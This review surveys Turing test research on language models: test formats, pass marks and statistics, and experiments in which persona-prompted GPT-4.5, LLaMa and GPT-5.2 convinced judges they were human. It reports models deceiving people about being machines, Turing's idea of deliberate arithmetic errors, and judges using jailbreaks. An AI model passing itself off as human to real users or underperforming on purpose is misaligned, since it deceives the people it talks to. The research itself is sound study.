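# Language Models and the Turing Test over the Next Fifty Years

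## What is the Turing test, and what counts as passing it?

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can pass for a person in a typed conversation. A judge exchanges messages with hidden players, one of whom may be a machine, and then decides whether each one is a person or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test, which he called the imitation game, in *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950). He meant it to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. For decades the test attracted much debate but few serious candidates. Since 2023, however, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have done well in several versions of it. How well they do depends heavily on the rules and on the score that counts as a pass, and Turing specified neither precisely.

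### The imitation game

In its first version, the game has three human players: a man, a woman and a judge, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The judge questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. The man and woman answer by teleprinter so that the judge can't hear their voices. If the judge asks about the length of X's hair and X is the man, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches.

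Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would decide wrongly as often as before. The judge may ask about almost any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The imagined player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Later in the article, Turing explained that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

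Turing's article never settles on one version of the test. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counted four pairings of hidden players: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Turing wanted "average" judges and said in a 1952 broadcast that they should not be experts on machines, but he didn't specify how many judges to use or how to choose them. Gonçalves concludes that Turing meant a thought experiment, and that nobody has ever run a true Turing test, because a valid machine player would have to acquire human fallibility through learning, without special preparation for the game. Some of Turing's text supports this, but it is hard to reconcile with the passage on deliberate mistakes and with his suggestion that people wait until the end of the century and then do the experiment.

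### One hidden player or two

Experimenters today use two forms of the test. In the three-party form, the judge chats on a split screen with a human and a machine, both trying to seem human, and decides which is the human. In the two-party form, the judge talks to a single hidden player and says whether it is human or machine. Researchers call the hidden players witnesses, a word Turing also used. He knew the two-party form too, and compared it to a viva voce, an oral exam that shows whether a student understands something or has merely learnt it by heart.

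Neither form usually keeps the gender element of Turing's game. On one reading of his article, the man and the machine should both pretend to be women, which has the advantage that both witnesses must deceive. But *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) points out that judges who think they are telling men from women do not know that a machine may be present, and so may question it less closely.

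The choice between the two-party and three-party forms affects the result. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in the two-party form because it is simpler to run and because an odd or dull human competitor cannot affect the verdict. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) returned to the form with two witnesses and explained why it should be harder for machines to pass. The judge can compare a machine directly with a real person instead of with a mental picture of how people write. The judge also knows that exactly one witness is human, and so cannot fall into calling every witness human or every witness a machine.

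How hard the judge probes may matter as much as the number of witnesses. Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is no single Turing test, only a family of similar ones, and borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's contrast between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. The same model could pass with an ordinary person having a brief chat, who may have no interest in exposing a machine, but fail with an expert running a careful experiment, who looks for the places where a machine is likely to fail.

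### What a language model is

A large language model is a program that continues text. It calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the words so far, then picks one, adds it and repeats the process. In pretraining, its developer adjusts the parameters, the many billions of numbers inside the model, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Since people wrote most of that text, a pretrained model can continue a quarrel or a love letter about as readily as an encyclopedia entry. In post-training, the developer rewards some kinds of answer over others to turn the model into a helpful, polite assistant that will usually admit to being an AI. A prompt is text that the model receives before or during the conversation. It doesn't change the parameters, but every reply continues from it, so it can make the model write very differently from the usual assistant.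 In their 2026 experiments, Jones and Bergen gave some models a bare prompt, which explained the game and told them to convince the judge that they were human. Others received a persona prompt, which also told them to be an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The models did much better with the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen commented that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

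### Three pass marks

The usual score in a three-party test is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. The judge is right in the remaining games, so if the machine wins 30% of games, the judges' accuracy is 70%.

The lowest of the common pass marks, a 30% win rate, comes from a forecast. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Many later writers turned this prediction into a rule for passing. *Who are you?* (2026) separates the prediction from the criterion, and in 2024 Jones and Bergen called the 30% benchmark arbitrary. They have a point, since a judge who is right 70% of the time is doing better than chance.

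Indistinguishability is the stricter standard. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance, meaning its win rate is not below 50%.

A third pass mark comes from Turing's own question, which requires the machine to fool judges as often as a man does when he pretends to be a woman. If men succeed in 20% of games, 20% is enough for the machine. Researchers therefore have to run the man-woman game first, with similar judges, a step the standard three-party test leaves out.

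Suppose judges pick a machine as the human in 40 of 100 games, a win rate of 40%, and are right in the other 60. The machine easily passes the mark taken from Turing's forecast, which allowed judges to be right up to 70% of the time. It falls ten points short of the 50% expected if it were indistinguishable from a human, but experimenters also need to know whether bad luck could explain the gap, and that depends on the number of games. If judges were only guessing, the win rate over *n* games would scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/*n*). For 100 games, the standard deviation is 5 points, and guessing would produce 40 wins or fewer only about 3% of the time. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the machine fails. For 50 games, the standard deviation is 7 points, and guessing would produce 20 wins or fewer about 10% of the time. This is above the threshold, so the same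 40% win rate counts as a pass.

Something close to this happened in one of the 2026 experiments, when OpenAI's GPT-4.5, given only the bare prompt, won 32 of 76 games (42%) against people recruited online. Jones and Bergen found that this was not significantly below chance. Against undergraduates, the model won 18 of 65 games and clearly failed. Jones and Bergen do not consider the bare-prompt models to have robustly passed.

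Any experiment that uses this standard has the same weakness, because a machine passes when the experimenters fail to find a difference, and a small or careless experiment is less likely to find one. Jones and Bergen guard against this by including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges who guessed at random would take ELIZA for the human about half the time. This is a good check on inattentive judges, but it can't make up for too few games. ELIZA scores so far below 50% that an experiment can be large enough to detect that difference and still too small to detect a gap of eight points.

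Some researchers apply the same standard on another scale. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a paper on a Turing test in Finland, used the identification ratio, which is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total number of verdicts, including undecided ones. A ratio of 1 means every verdict was right, and 0 is chance level. If 60 verdicts are right, 40 are wrong and none are undecided, the ratio is 0.2.

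A 50% score means something different in a two-party test, because judges assess machines and people in separate games, and the rates at which they judge each to be human need not add up to 100%. In the 2024 experiment, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games and real people for human in only 67%. Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4's result as a pass because 54% is not below chance. Giunti (2026), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, applies a stricter condition, which requires judges to mistake the machine for a person at least as often as they correctly recognise a person. GPT-4 failed that condition. In a three-party test, each verdict covers both the machine and the person, so Giunti's condition is equivalent to a win rate of at least 50%. Giunti also allows relative criteria, which measure how close a machine comes to human performance. A simple ratio would put GPT-4 at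 about 0.8 of the human level in the 2024 experiment, the same ratio as a 40% win rate to a 50% one.

### Why perfect imitation scores 50%

Suppose a machine is exactly as likely as a person to produce any given conversation. Let *s* measure how human a conversation looks to the judge, and let *M* be the machine's conversation and *H* the person's. The judge picks the machine as the human if *s*(*M*) is greater than *s*(*H*), and tosses a coin if they are equal. Because *M* and *H* come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to score higher, so the machine wins half the games. This holds for every possible *s*, so the judge's skill doesn't affect the result.

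A win rate reliably above 50% means that the machine writes differently from the people it competes with, and that judges take the difference as a sign that it is human. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 reached 73% in the five-minute experiments of 2026, so someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or clashes with the judge's idea of an AI. Even ELIZA won some votes because judges did not expect an AI to be so rude. The effect also appears among people who only read the transcripts. In *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues found that such readers judged the best GPT-4 witness human more often than they did actual humans.

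In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue that a machine's best possible score is 50%, and that anything higher is a sign of a badly run experiment. They were criticizing the two-party result for GPT-4, but the argument does not apply there, because real people scored 67% and a perfect imitation would have done the same. The claim is also too strong for three-party tests. A machine can score above 50% in a well-run test if judges have mistaken beliefs about how people write, or if it imitates the kind of person who would beat most others as a witness. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they, too, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

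Such high scores are unlikely to last, because judges can learn to form a more accurate picture of people and of machines. A model that wins 50% of its games in 2035 may be a much better imitator than one that won 73% a decade earlier, if its judges know what to look for. The win rate has little room to rise, so progress should show up as models still winning about 50% under harder conditions. Jones and Bergen propose tests that last an hour or several hours, judges with expertise in AI or psychology, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. Rahimov and colleagues also pay the human witness a bonus when the judge gets the answer right, which gives the witness a reason to help the judge.

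For the years 2026 to 2076 there are, then, three claims to forecast, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others:

- Language models pass the short test, a conversation of about 5 to 15 minutes with judges who have no special training. The mark here is a three-party win rate not below 50%.
- Language models pass the long expert test, at the same mark. It lasts for hours, the judges know how such models work, and the human witnesses all try to help expose the machine.
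- The Turing test becomes routine coursework, so that students run one, or build a system that passes one, as an ordinary exercise. Cheap models make this easier, but it also requires teachers who still think the exercise worth setting.

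## Do today's language models pass the short test?

Today's language models can pass the short test if someone tells them what kind of person to play. With such a persona prompt, three models have reached a three-party win rate not below 50%: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran at UC San Diego. They released their first three-party results in March 2025 and published the full paper, with a longer follow-up test, in May 2026.

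### How the three-party experiments worked

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates, who received course credit, and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The students' average age was 21 and the Prolific workers' was 39. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness. In each round the software matched two people at random, added a machine and gave the judge up to five minutes. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. At the end the judge said which one they thought was human, how confident they were and why. Jones and Bergen didn't tell judges whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes between rounds.

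The 1,023 games in the study lasted a median of 4.2 minutes. The judge and each witness exchanged about eight messages, four from each, which is enough for a greeting and a few questions.

Over four rounds, a judge faced GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, one of those two models with the bare prompt, and either GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the bare prompt or ELIZA. No judge met GPT-4.5 with the persona more than once, so one gullible judge could do little to raise its score. Even the bare prompt gave the models some help, because it contained recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as the pay offered to the Prolific workers or the current psychology courses. The software also delayed each reply according to its length, because people take time to type.

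Jones and Bergen chose GPT-4.5, LLaMa and the persona prompt after a trial with seven models and five prompts. A trial can overstate how good its best performers are, because some will have been lucky, but the main experiments tested them again in new games. Jones and Bergen also preregistered the work, which means they recorded their hypotheses before they collected the data and couldn't change the pass mark afterwards. They ran the undergraduate experiment first, then used the Prolific one to check whether the result held for different people.

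### The win rates

| Machine witness | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) | 72.8% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 56.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Bare | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | Bare | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) | 35.5% |
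| ELIZA | None | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | Bare | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) | 21.6% |

Jones and Bergen first applied the usual pass mark by asking whether each win rate was significantly below 50%. They then asked whether each was significantly above 50%. Nobody had proposed this second test as a requirement for passing, but a machine can't get through it merely by being tested in too small an experiment.

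GPT-4.5 with the persona met the harder standard in both groups. Its score was nearly four standard deviations above what you'd expect from guessing among undergraduates, and about six above among Prolific workers. Luck or a small number of games can't plausibly explain results that far from chance.

LLaMa's pass is less secure. Its win rate was clearly above 50% among Prolific workers, but among undergraduates it won 49 of 108 games. Guessing would produce 49 or fewer wins about one time in five, so the result counts as a pass, but it is also compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. If the true rate were 40%, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the shortfall about one time in three.

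ELIZA's win rate was significantly below 50% in both groups, so most judges were trying. Both models with the persona scored significantly higher than ELIZA. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt did not score significantly higher than ELIZA in either group, although they are far more capable programs.

Undergraduates were harder to fool than Prolific workers, whichever machine they faced. For LLaMa with the persona the gap was almost 20 percentage points. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on what they had in common, such as the latest slang or the best lunch spots on campus. But the human witnesses were also students, so the machines had to compete with people who could answer questions about these things well. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from sharper judges and how much from stronger human competitors.

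Jones and Bergen argue that the models deserve credit for passing even though they need the persona. They reason that every AI system, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model so that it no longer needed the prompt. This is a good answer if the question is what a model can do. But the 73% comes from one model with one prompt, and another prompt might give a very different figure.

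Jones and Bergen also doubt that the persona wins only through superficial tricks such as slang and careless grammar. They argue that a machine might fail for superficial reasons, but that to succeed in a three-party test it must appear more human than half of the real people it meets. This argument is weaker, because a machine that makes typos can beat a person who types carefully if the judge treats typos as proof of humanity, even if the rest of its imitation is shallow. Some judges in these experiments gave typos as the reason for their choice.

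### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes may be too short to expose a good imitation, so Jones and Bergen ran a third preregistered experiment, with 205 new participants from Prolific, in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes. The judge and each witness exchanged a median of 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona prompt.

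Both models passed again. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%) and LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%), while ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). After a correction for the number of tests, GPT-5's margin above 50% was borderline significant, and LLaMa's score did not differ significantly from 50%.

The extra time may still have helped the judges. The fairest comparison is with the five-minute games on Prolific, where LLaMa had the same prompt and won 65%. In the 15-minute games, its score was nine points lower, and ELIZA's was nearly eleven points lower. Either drop alone could be due to chance, but both are in the direction one would expect if more time helped. Judges who faced LLaMa in the five-minute experiments also did better in longer games. But judges in the 15-minute games were no more accurate when they exchanged more messages.

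GPT-5's score of 59% probably doesn't mean that it is worse at the test than GPT-4.5, which reached 76% on Prolific. LLaMa, which hadn't changed, scored nine points lower under the new conditions. A similar effect on GPT-5 would account for more than half of the drop, and there were too few games to draw any conclusion about the rest.

### Earlier tests with one witness

Before 2025, the larger experiments with language models mostly used the two-party form. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. Each player chatted with a partner for two minutes, with 20 seconds to write each message, and then guessed whether the partner was a person or a bot. AI21 Labs, the company behind the game, used several models, including GPT-4 and its own Jurassic-2, and gave them a wide range of personas. Players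 guessed correctly in 73% of games with a person, but they mistook the bot for a person in 40% of games with a bot.

This is by far the largest Turing test, but its rules were loose. Each player was both judge and witness, and many pretended to be bots for fun. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in people's messages. The game also had no simple program like ELIZA for comparison, so it is hard to tell how many players were choosing answers without thinking.

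*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, which Jones and Bergen first released in October 2023, reported a public test in which unpaid volunteers recruited through social media held five-minute conversations. In the 4,730 games analysed, judges called GPT-4 human between 6% and 49.7% of the time, depending on the prompt. They called GPT-3.5, an older model, human no more than 20% of the time, less often than ELIZA (22%). They called real people human 66% of the time. The software chose the more successful prompts more often, so the 49.7% comes from 855 games and the 6% from only 18. Some of the human witnesses pretended to be machines, which probably made the 66% lower than it would have been in a serious test.

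Jones and Bergen tightened the procedure for the 2024 experiment by preregistering it, paying 500 people on Prolific and having each of them play a single round. GPT-4 was judged human in 54% of games, though the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 44% to 63%. GPT-3.5 scored 50%, not significantly less than GPT-4, and ELIZA scored 22% again. A version published in 2025 added a repeat with undergraduates, using GPT-4o with the same prompt. The students judged GPT-4o human in 77% of games, compared with 71% for real people.

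### How much have the models improved?

| First reported | Form | Time limit | Judges | Machine with the best result | Its score | Real people's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Two-party | 2 minutes | Online players | Several models, pooled | 40% | 73% |
| October 2023 | Two-party | 5 minutes | Volunteers from social media | GPT-4 | 49.7% | 66% |
| May 2024 | Two-party | 5 minutes | Prolific workers | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% |
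| June 2025 | Two-party | 5 minutes | Undergraduates | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% |
| March 2025 | Three-party | 5 minutes | Undergraduates and Prolific workers | GPT-4.5 | 73% | Not separate |
| May 2026 | Three-party | 15 minutes | Prolific workers | GPT-5 | 59% | Not separate |

In the two-party tests, people's scores stayed between 66% and 73% while the machines' scores rose. The ratio of the machine's score to the human score was about 0.55 in the 2023 game, 0.75 in the public test, 0.81 in the 2024 experiment and 1.08 in the repeat with undergraduates. This looks like steady progress from just over half the human level to slightly above it in about two years.

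Some of that progress is real, but these figures don't measure it well, because each test changed several things at once. The judges were anonymous players, then volunteers, then paid workers, then students. Conversations grew from two minutes to five. Jones and Bergen also had more time to find a good prompt, and they carried the best one forward from each round to the next. Win rates from three-party tests can't be added to the series, because a 50% win rate in those tests already means the machine matches people.

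GPT-3.5's results show how much a score can change for reasons other than a better model. In the public test, it was given the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4, and judges called it human in only 14% of 28 games. In the 2024 experiment, with a lightly edited version of that prompt, it scored 50%. OpenAI may have updated GPT-3.5 in between, but the players had also changed, from volunteers who could play as often as they liked to paid workers who played once. ELIZA scored 22% in both tests, but its score may not reliably correct for differences between groups of judges, because people who easily spot a crude program may vary a great deal in how well they spot a fluent one.

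GPT-4o's results are even further apart. Undergraduates judged it human in 77% of two-party games when it had a persona, but picked it over a fellow student in only 17% of three-party games when it had the bare prompt. A trend line through one of these figures would give a very different forecast from a trend line through the other.

Comparisons within a single experiment are safer, because the judges and the rules are the same. In the public test, GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 with each of the four prompts that Jones and Bergen gave both models. In the three-party experiments, GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt won 35.5% of its games and GPT-4o won 21.6%. The stronger model did better in both cases, although in 2024 the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was too small to be reliable. The tests have also become harder. In 2023 no machine matched people in a five-minute two-party chat, and by 2026 two models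 had passed a 15-minute three-party test. The models, or at least the combination of model and prompt, have clearly improved since 2023, but nobody can say by how many points a year.

Nobody can now exactly repeat the test that produced the 73% result, because OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5. LLaMa is more useful for comparisons over time. Meta has released it for anyone to download, so researchers could include the same version, with the same prompt, in every new test.

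### Tests of newer models

Published tests lag well behind the release of new models. The newest model in any published three-party test appears to be GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 and which passed a Finnish test in May 2026. No published Turing test seems to have used a model released in 2026. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) came out in October, but its newest model is GPT-5, and GPT-5's own verdicts as a judge date from September 2025.

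Some researchers have moved on to the harder question of whether a machine can pass for one particular person. *Who are you?* describes a system that imitates one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues chatted for up to ten minutes with the system and the real author, and 13 of them correctly picked the author. In ten other games, judges chose between the system and a friend imitating the author, and they picked the system seven times.

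Neither result differs significantly from guessing. With only 20 games, however, judges would have had to be right 15 times to do significantly better than chance. The 13 correct verdicts may mean that the author's friends can usually tell, and the researchers treat the figures as only suggestive.

### What the judges asked

Turing imagined that judges would set chess problems and sums. In the five-minute experiments of 2025, only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's job or day. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50% of games, and whether the witness was human in 19%.

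Jones and Bergen found that judges were right most often when they wrote something very odd, such as nonsense words or random letters, or used a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. Few judges tried either. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, which they can draw on when they answer.

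These figures don't prove that odd messages expose machines. Good judges may be more likely to try them, and a judge who already suspects a machine may try a jailbreak to confirm it. To find out, experimenters would have to choose some judges at random, tell them to use a particular method, and compare their accuracy with that of the other judges.

Advice for judges may also go out of date. In the two-party test of 2024, asking about human experiences was one of the better approaches. Judges who did so were right 75% of the time, compared with 78% for those who asked logic and maths questions. A year later, in the three-party test, asking about human experiences ranked near the bottom. Both the models and the form of the test had changed, so it isn't clear that this approach no longer helps judges.

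Personal questions had already proved to be of little help in the 2023 game. Jannai and colleagues looked at hundreds of thousands of conversations with bots about opinions and relationships, and players identified the bot in about 60% of them, the same as for bots in general. They did better, at 68%, when the conversation turned to wars and other international conflicts, and slightly better, at 65%, when they asked for something that an AI would normally refuse to do. Players who commented on spelling were right only 55% of the time, since the company had told some of its bots to make mistakes. Vulgar bots were the hardest to catch, at 52%, because players associated bad manners with people.

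When judges explained their verdicts in 2025, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing (27% of reasons) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many said they could just tell. The most accurate verdicts came from judges who noticed how a witness handled questions, for example by always asking one back, or who noticed that a witness didn't know something. A model knows far more than any one person, so it has to choose the right things to pretend not to know.

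Knowing about AI did not consistently help judges. In the 2023 public test, judges who said they knew something about language models were more accurate, and judges improved as they played more games. Jones and Bergen found no benefit from such knowledge in 2024, and in the three-party experiments neither knowledge of the models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference. In all of these experiments, though, participants rated their own knowledge, and the researchers did not set out to recruit experts.

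People outside the laboratory are probably worse at spotting a machine than these judges, who knew they might be talking to one and had no other task. Jones told UC San Diego that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human.

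## Why do some tests still catch the models?

In two three-party tests published early in 2025, judges caught versions of GPT-4 almost every time. A few weeks later, Jones and Bergen released their first three-party results, in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. The experiments differed in the model, its instructions, the time allowed and the judges, and each of these can change the score.

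### Two tests that GPT-4 failed

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According to Turing*, tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely than earlier experimenters. They set no time limit and also ran the man-woman game, to compare the machine with men posing as women, as Turing's question requires. Only one participant took the model, GPT-4-Turbo, for the human. The choice of pass mark hardly matters here, because a machine that fools one judge can match the men only if the men fool almost nobody.

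Restrepo Echavarría (2025) ran ten games with different judges and human witnesses, and the judges identified GPT-4 in nine of them. Judges who were guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. With only ten games, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. The judges explained, in effect, that the machine had answered more intelligently than the person.

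In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, a reply to a paper of the same title, Giunti (2025) argued that the criteria were too rigid and the data too limited to show that GPT-4 fails. The objection about the data is partly right. Ten games are enough to show that these judges could tell GPT-4 from a human, but not whether other judges could, or whether the same model would have failed with other instructions.

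### Was it the model, the prompt or the time?

Jones and Bergen mention failures of this kind and note that the models were older. The models' age partly explains the failures, but GPT-4 with a persona prompt had already scored 54% in the two-party test of 2024, compared with 67% for real people.

A second witness makes the test harder for the model, though probably not by enough to explain nine catches in ten. Suppose judges form an impression of how human each witness seems and say "human" when it exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose also that impressions of people and of GPT-4 vary equally around different averages. The 2024 percentages then put GPT-4 about a third of a standard deviation below people. A judge comparing the two side by side would be right with probability Φ((*z*(0.67) − *z*(0.54))/√2), or about 59%, where *z* turns a percentage into standard deviations and Φ turns it back.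 At that rate, judges would get at least nine of ten verdicts right only about 4% of the time.

The prompt explains more. GPT-4o is newer than either of the models that failed, but when it had only the bare prompt, undergraduates correctly identified it in 45 of 54 three-party games (83%), with five minutes at most. A true rate of 83% would produce nine or ten correct verdicts in ten games about half the time. Restrepo Echavarría's result is therefore roughly what we would expect from a model of that generation without a good persona, even in a short game. The judges' remarks fit this explanation, since a model in its usual assistant role tends to display its knowledge.

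Longer games may also have helped judges catch the models, particularly in the test by Temtsin and colleagues, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of game length. Doing so would require testing the same model with the same prompt and similar judges, with and without a time limit.

### How much the prompt can change

Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, kept the model fixed and varied the prompt. Undergraduates held two-party conversations of up to five minutes, most of them with GPT-4o or a real person as the witness. Another 50 participants from the same pool then each read 50 transcripts and said whether the witness was human. Readers judged GPT-4o human 84% of the time when the prompt called for informal writing with spelling and grammar mistakes, 64% when it called for a sarcastic, moody character, and 30% when it simply told the model to persuade the judge.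 They judged real people human 73% of the time.

Depending on its prompt, the same model scored well below people or well above them, a spread of 54 points. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by only 14 points when both had the bare prompt in three-party games. Scores from the two forms of the test aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough that a score is close to meaningless without its prompt.

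A model's result can depend partly on who wrote its prompt. A model may fail because its prompt was poor, and when a model passes with an excellent prompt, some of its success is due to a researcher who has spent years learning what judges believe. Researchers can publish the prompt to help others repeat the test, but that doesn't show how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the researcher.

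### A test in Finnish

One way around the problem is to let the model write its own prompt. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen told GPT-5.2 about their planned experiment and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model credible as the imitator. Its prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes short, casual messages, hesitates, forgets details, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. This persona closely resembles the one from San Diego.

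In the earlier experiments, models with the bare prompt seemed unable to work out what would look human. GPT-5.2 could, at least when someone asked for the instructions as a separate step. It may have learned how from published accounts of earlier tests, which would make its success less impressive but wouldn't make the imitation any worse.

Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail, and preregistered the prediction that judges would do better than chance. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In an earlier study with human players, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had also struggled to imitate Finns.

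The researchers recruited people through Tampere University, and 36 completed the game in May 2026. The judge typed a question to both a person and GPT-5.2 and saw their answers at the same time. After each pair of answers, the judge chose which was more likely to be the human's, rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. The judge gave a final verdict after at least three questions. The researchers counted any verdict with the lowest confidence rating as undecided.

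Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The identification ratio is therefore (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03, which is almost exactly chance. The 178 verdicts on single questions were similar, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. The model passed by the researchers' preregistered criterion.

The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, making this one of the longest tests of a language model by duration, but judges asked only about five questions on average and at most 13. Every participant was also answering somebody else's questions on the same screen. In the 15-minute games in San Diego, judges typically sent each witness about 11 messages. The Finnish judges had more time to think, but probably less conversation to judge from. Tests of whether longer games expose a machine should count exchanges as well as minutes.

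Two other features of the design may have helped GPT-5.2. The software instructed it to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a clue judges could have used. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge this and note that a difference in length would have been an artefact of the set-up, but they can't say how much the instruction affected the result. The experiment also had no weak opponent like ELIZA, so readers can't check whether these judges, who were busy with two tasks, would have caught a bad imitation.

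### Why the judges got it wrong

The judges' reasons suggest that many paid attention to the wrong thing. In 23 of the 178 single-question verdicts, they named colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Only 2 of those 23 verdicts were right, while 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In one exchange, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The machine answered with casual grammar and a missing comma, and the human recommended exercise and an early investment in Bitcoin. The judge mistook the machine for the human because of the style of its answer.

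Half of the judges began with language, but verdicts based on language of any kind had an identification ratio of −0.35, so reversing them would have been more accurate. Verdicts based on signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings, had a ratio of 0.14. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models had a ratio of 0.29, though from only 24 verdicts.

In earlier imitation games between people, language was the most reliable clue, because outsiders trying to pass as members of a group tend to get its way of speaking slightly wrong. GPT-5.2 doesn't have that difficulty in Finnish, but it succeeded partly because judges believed it did. That advantage could shrink, even if the model doesn't change, once people learn that a chatbot can write slang.

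### Judges who know the subject

In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) tested whether a language model could pass as a rock climber. The model handled the sport's facts and slang fluently, but it couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

This seems to conflict with the San Diego finding that questions about human experience are among the least useful. The difference may be whether the judge can check the answer. A judge can't tell a true account of being in love from one assembled out of novels, but a climber who has hung from the same kind of hold knows what people think about there. If so, questions about experience help when the judge and the human witness share that experience in detail and few people have written it down. But the Finnish and climbing studies also differed in their models and dates, so they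 aren't a controlled comparison of nationality with sport.

Models also have trouble passing as locals. In *A Turing Test for "Localness"*, Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker (2025) had 230 people chat with partners and judge whether each was a local or an outsider, and a human or a language model. Across 932 rounds, participants usually took the models for outsiders, though this is not the same as taking them for machines, since many people don't know the area either. Participants complained of vague descriptions of places, shallow feelings and a lack of personal memories. Judges who were right tended to combine several kinds of evidence, while those who were wrong often relied on one, such as the name of a well-known landmark.

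Segersven and Mannila argue in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* that people who work in a field have the unwritten knowledge needed to recognise competence in it. This suggests that a harder test could use judges from the relevant field, rather than the AI specialists most proposals have in mind. A nurse who has never studied language models might catch one posing as a nurse sooner than a computer scientist would, although none of these studies tested this.

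### What judge and witness have in common

A shared campus may have helped students judge better than Prolific workers in the five-minute tests, but the two groups also questioned witnesses differently. Students asked more logic and maths questions, while Prolific workers were more likely to ask about emotions or invite the witness to say something taboo. These different questions probably weren't the main reason students did better, because students were more accurate with all but one of the approaches that Jones and Bergen compared.

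A judge's background may affect accuracy more than the chance to ask questions does. In an earlier study, people who only read transcripts were 16 points less accurate than the judges who held the conversations, but the two groups came from different populations. When Rathi and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool of students, the gap fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Readers also agreed with the original verdict 68% of the time, up from 55%.

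A model may be easier to catch when the judge personally knows the person it is imitating. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) used a volunteer's private messages to build imitations of that person, then asked people to choose among possible replies. Five strangers chose the best imitations at least as often as the real replies, while seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. The groups were tiny, and the judges read replies instead of holding a conversation. Still, the difference is plausible, because strangers could judge only whether a reply sounded human, not whether it sounded like the volunteer.

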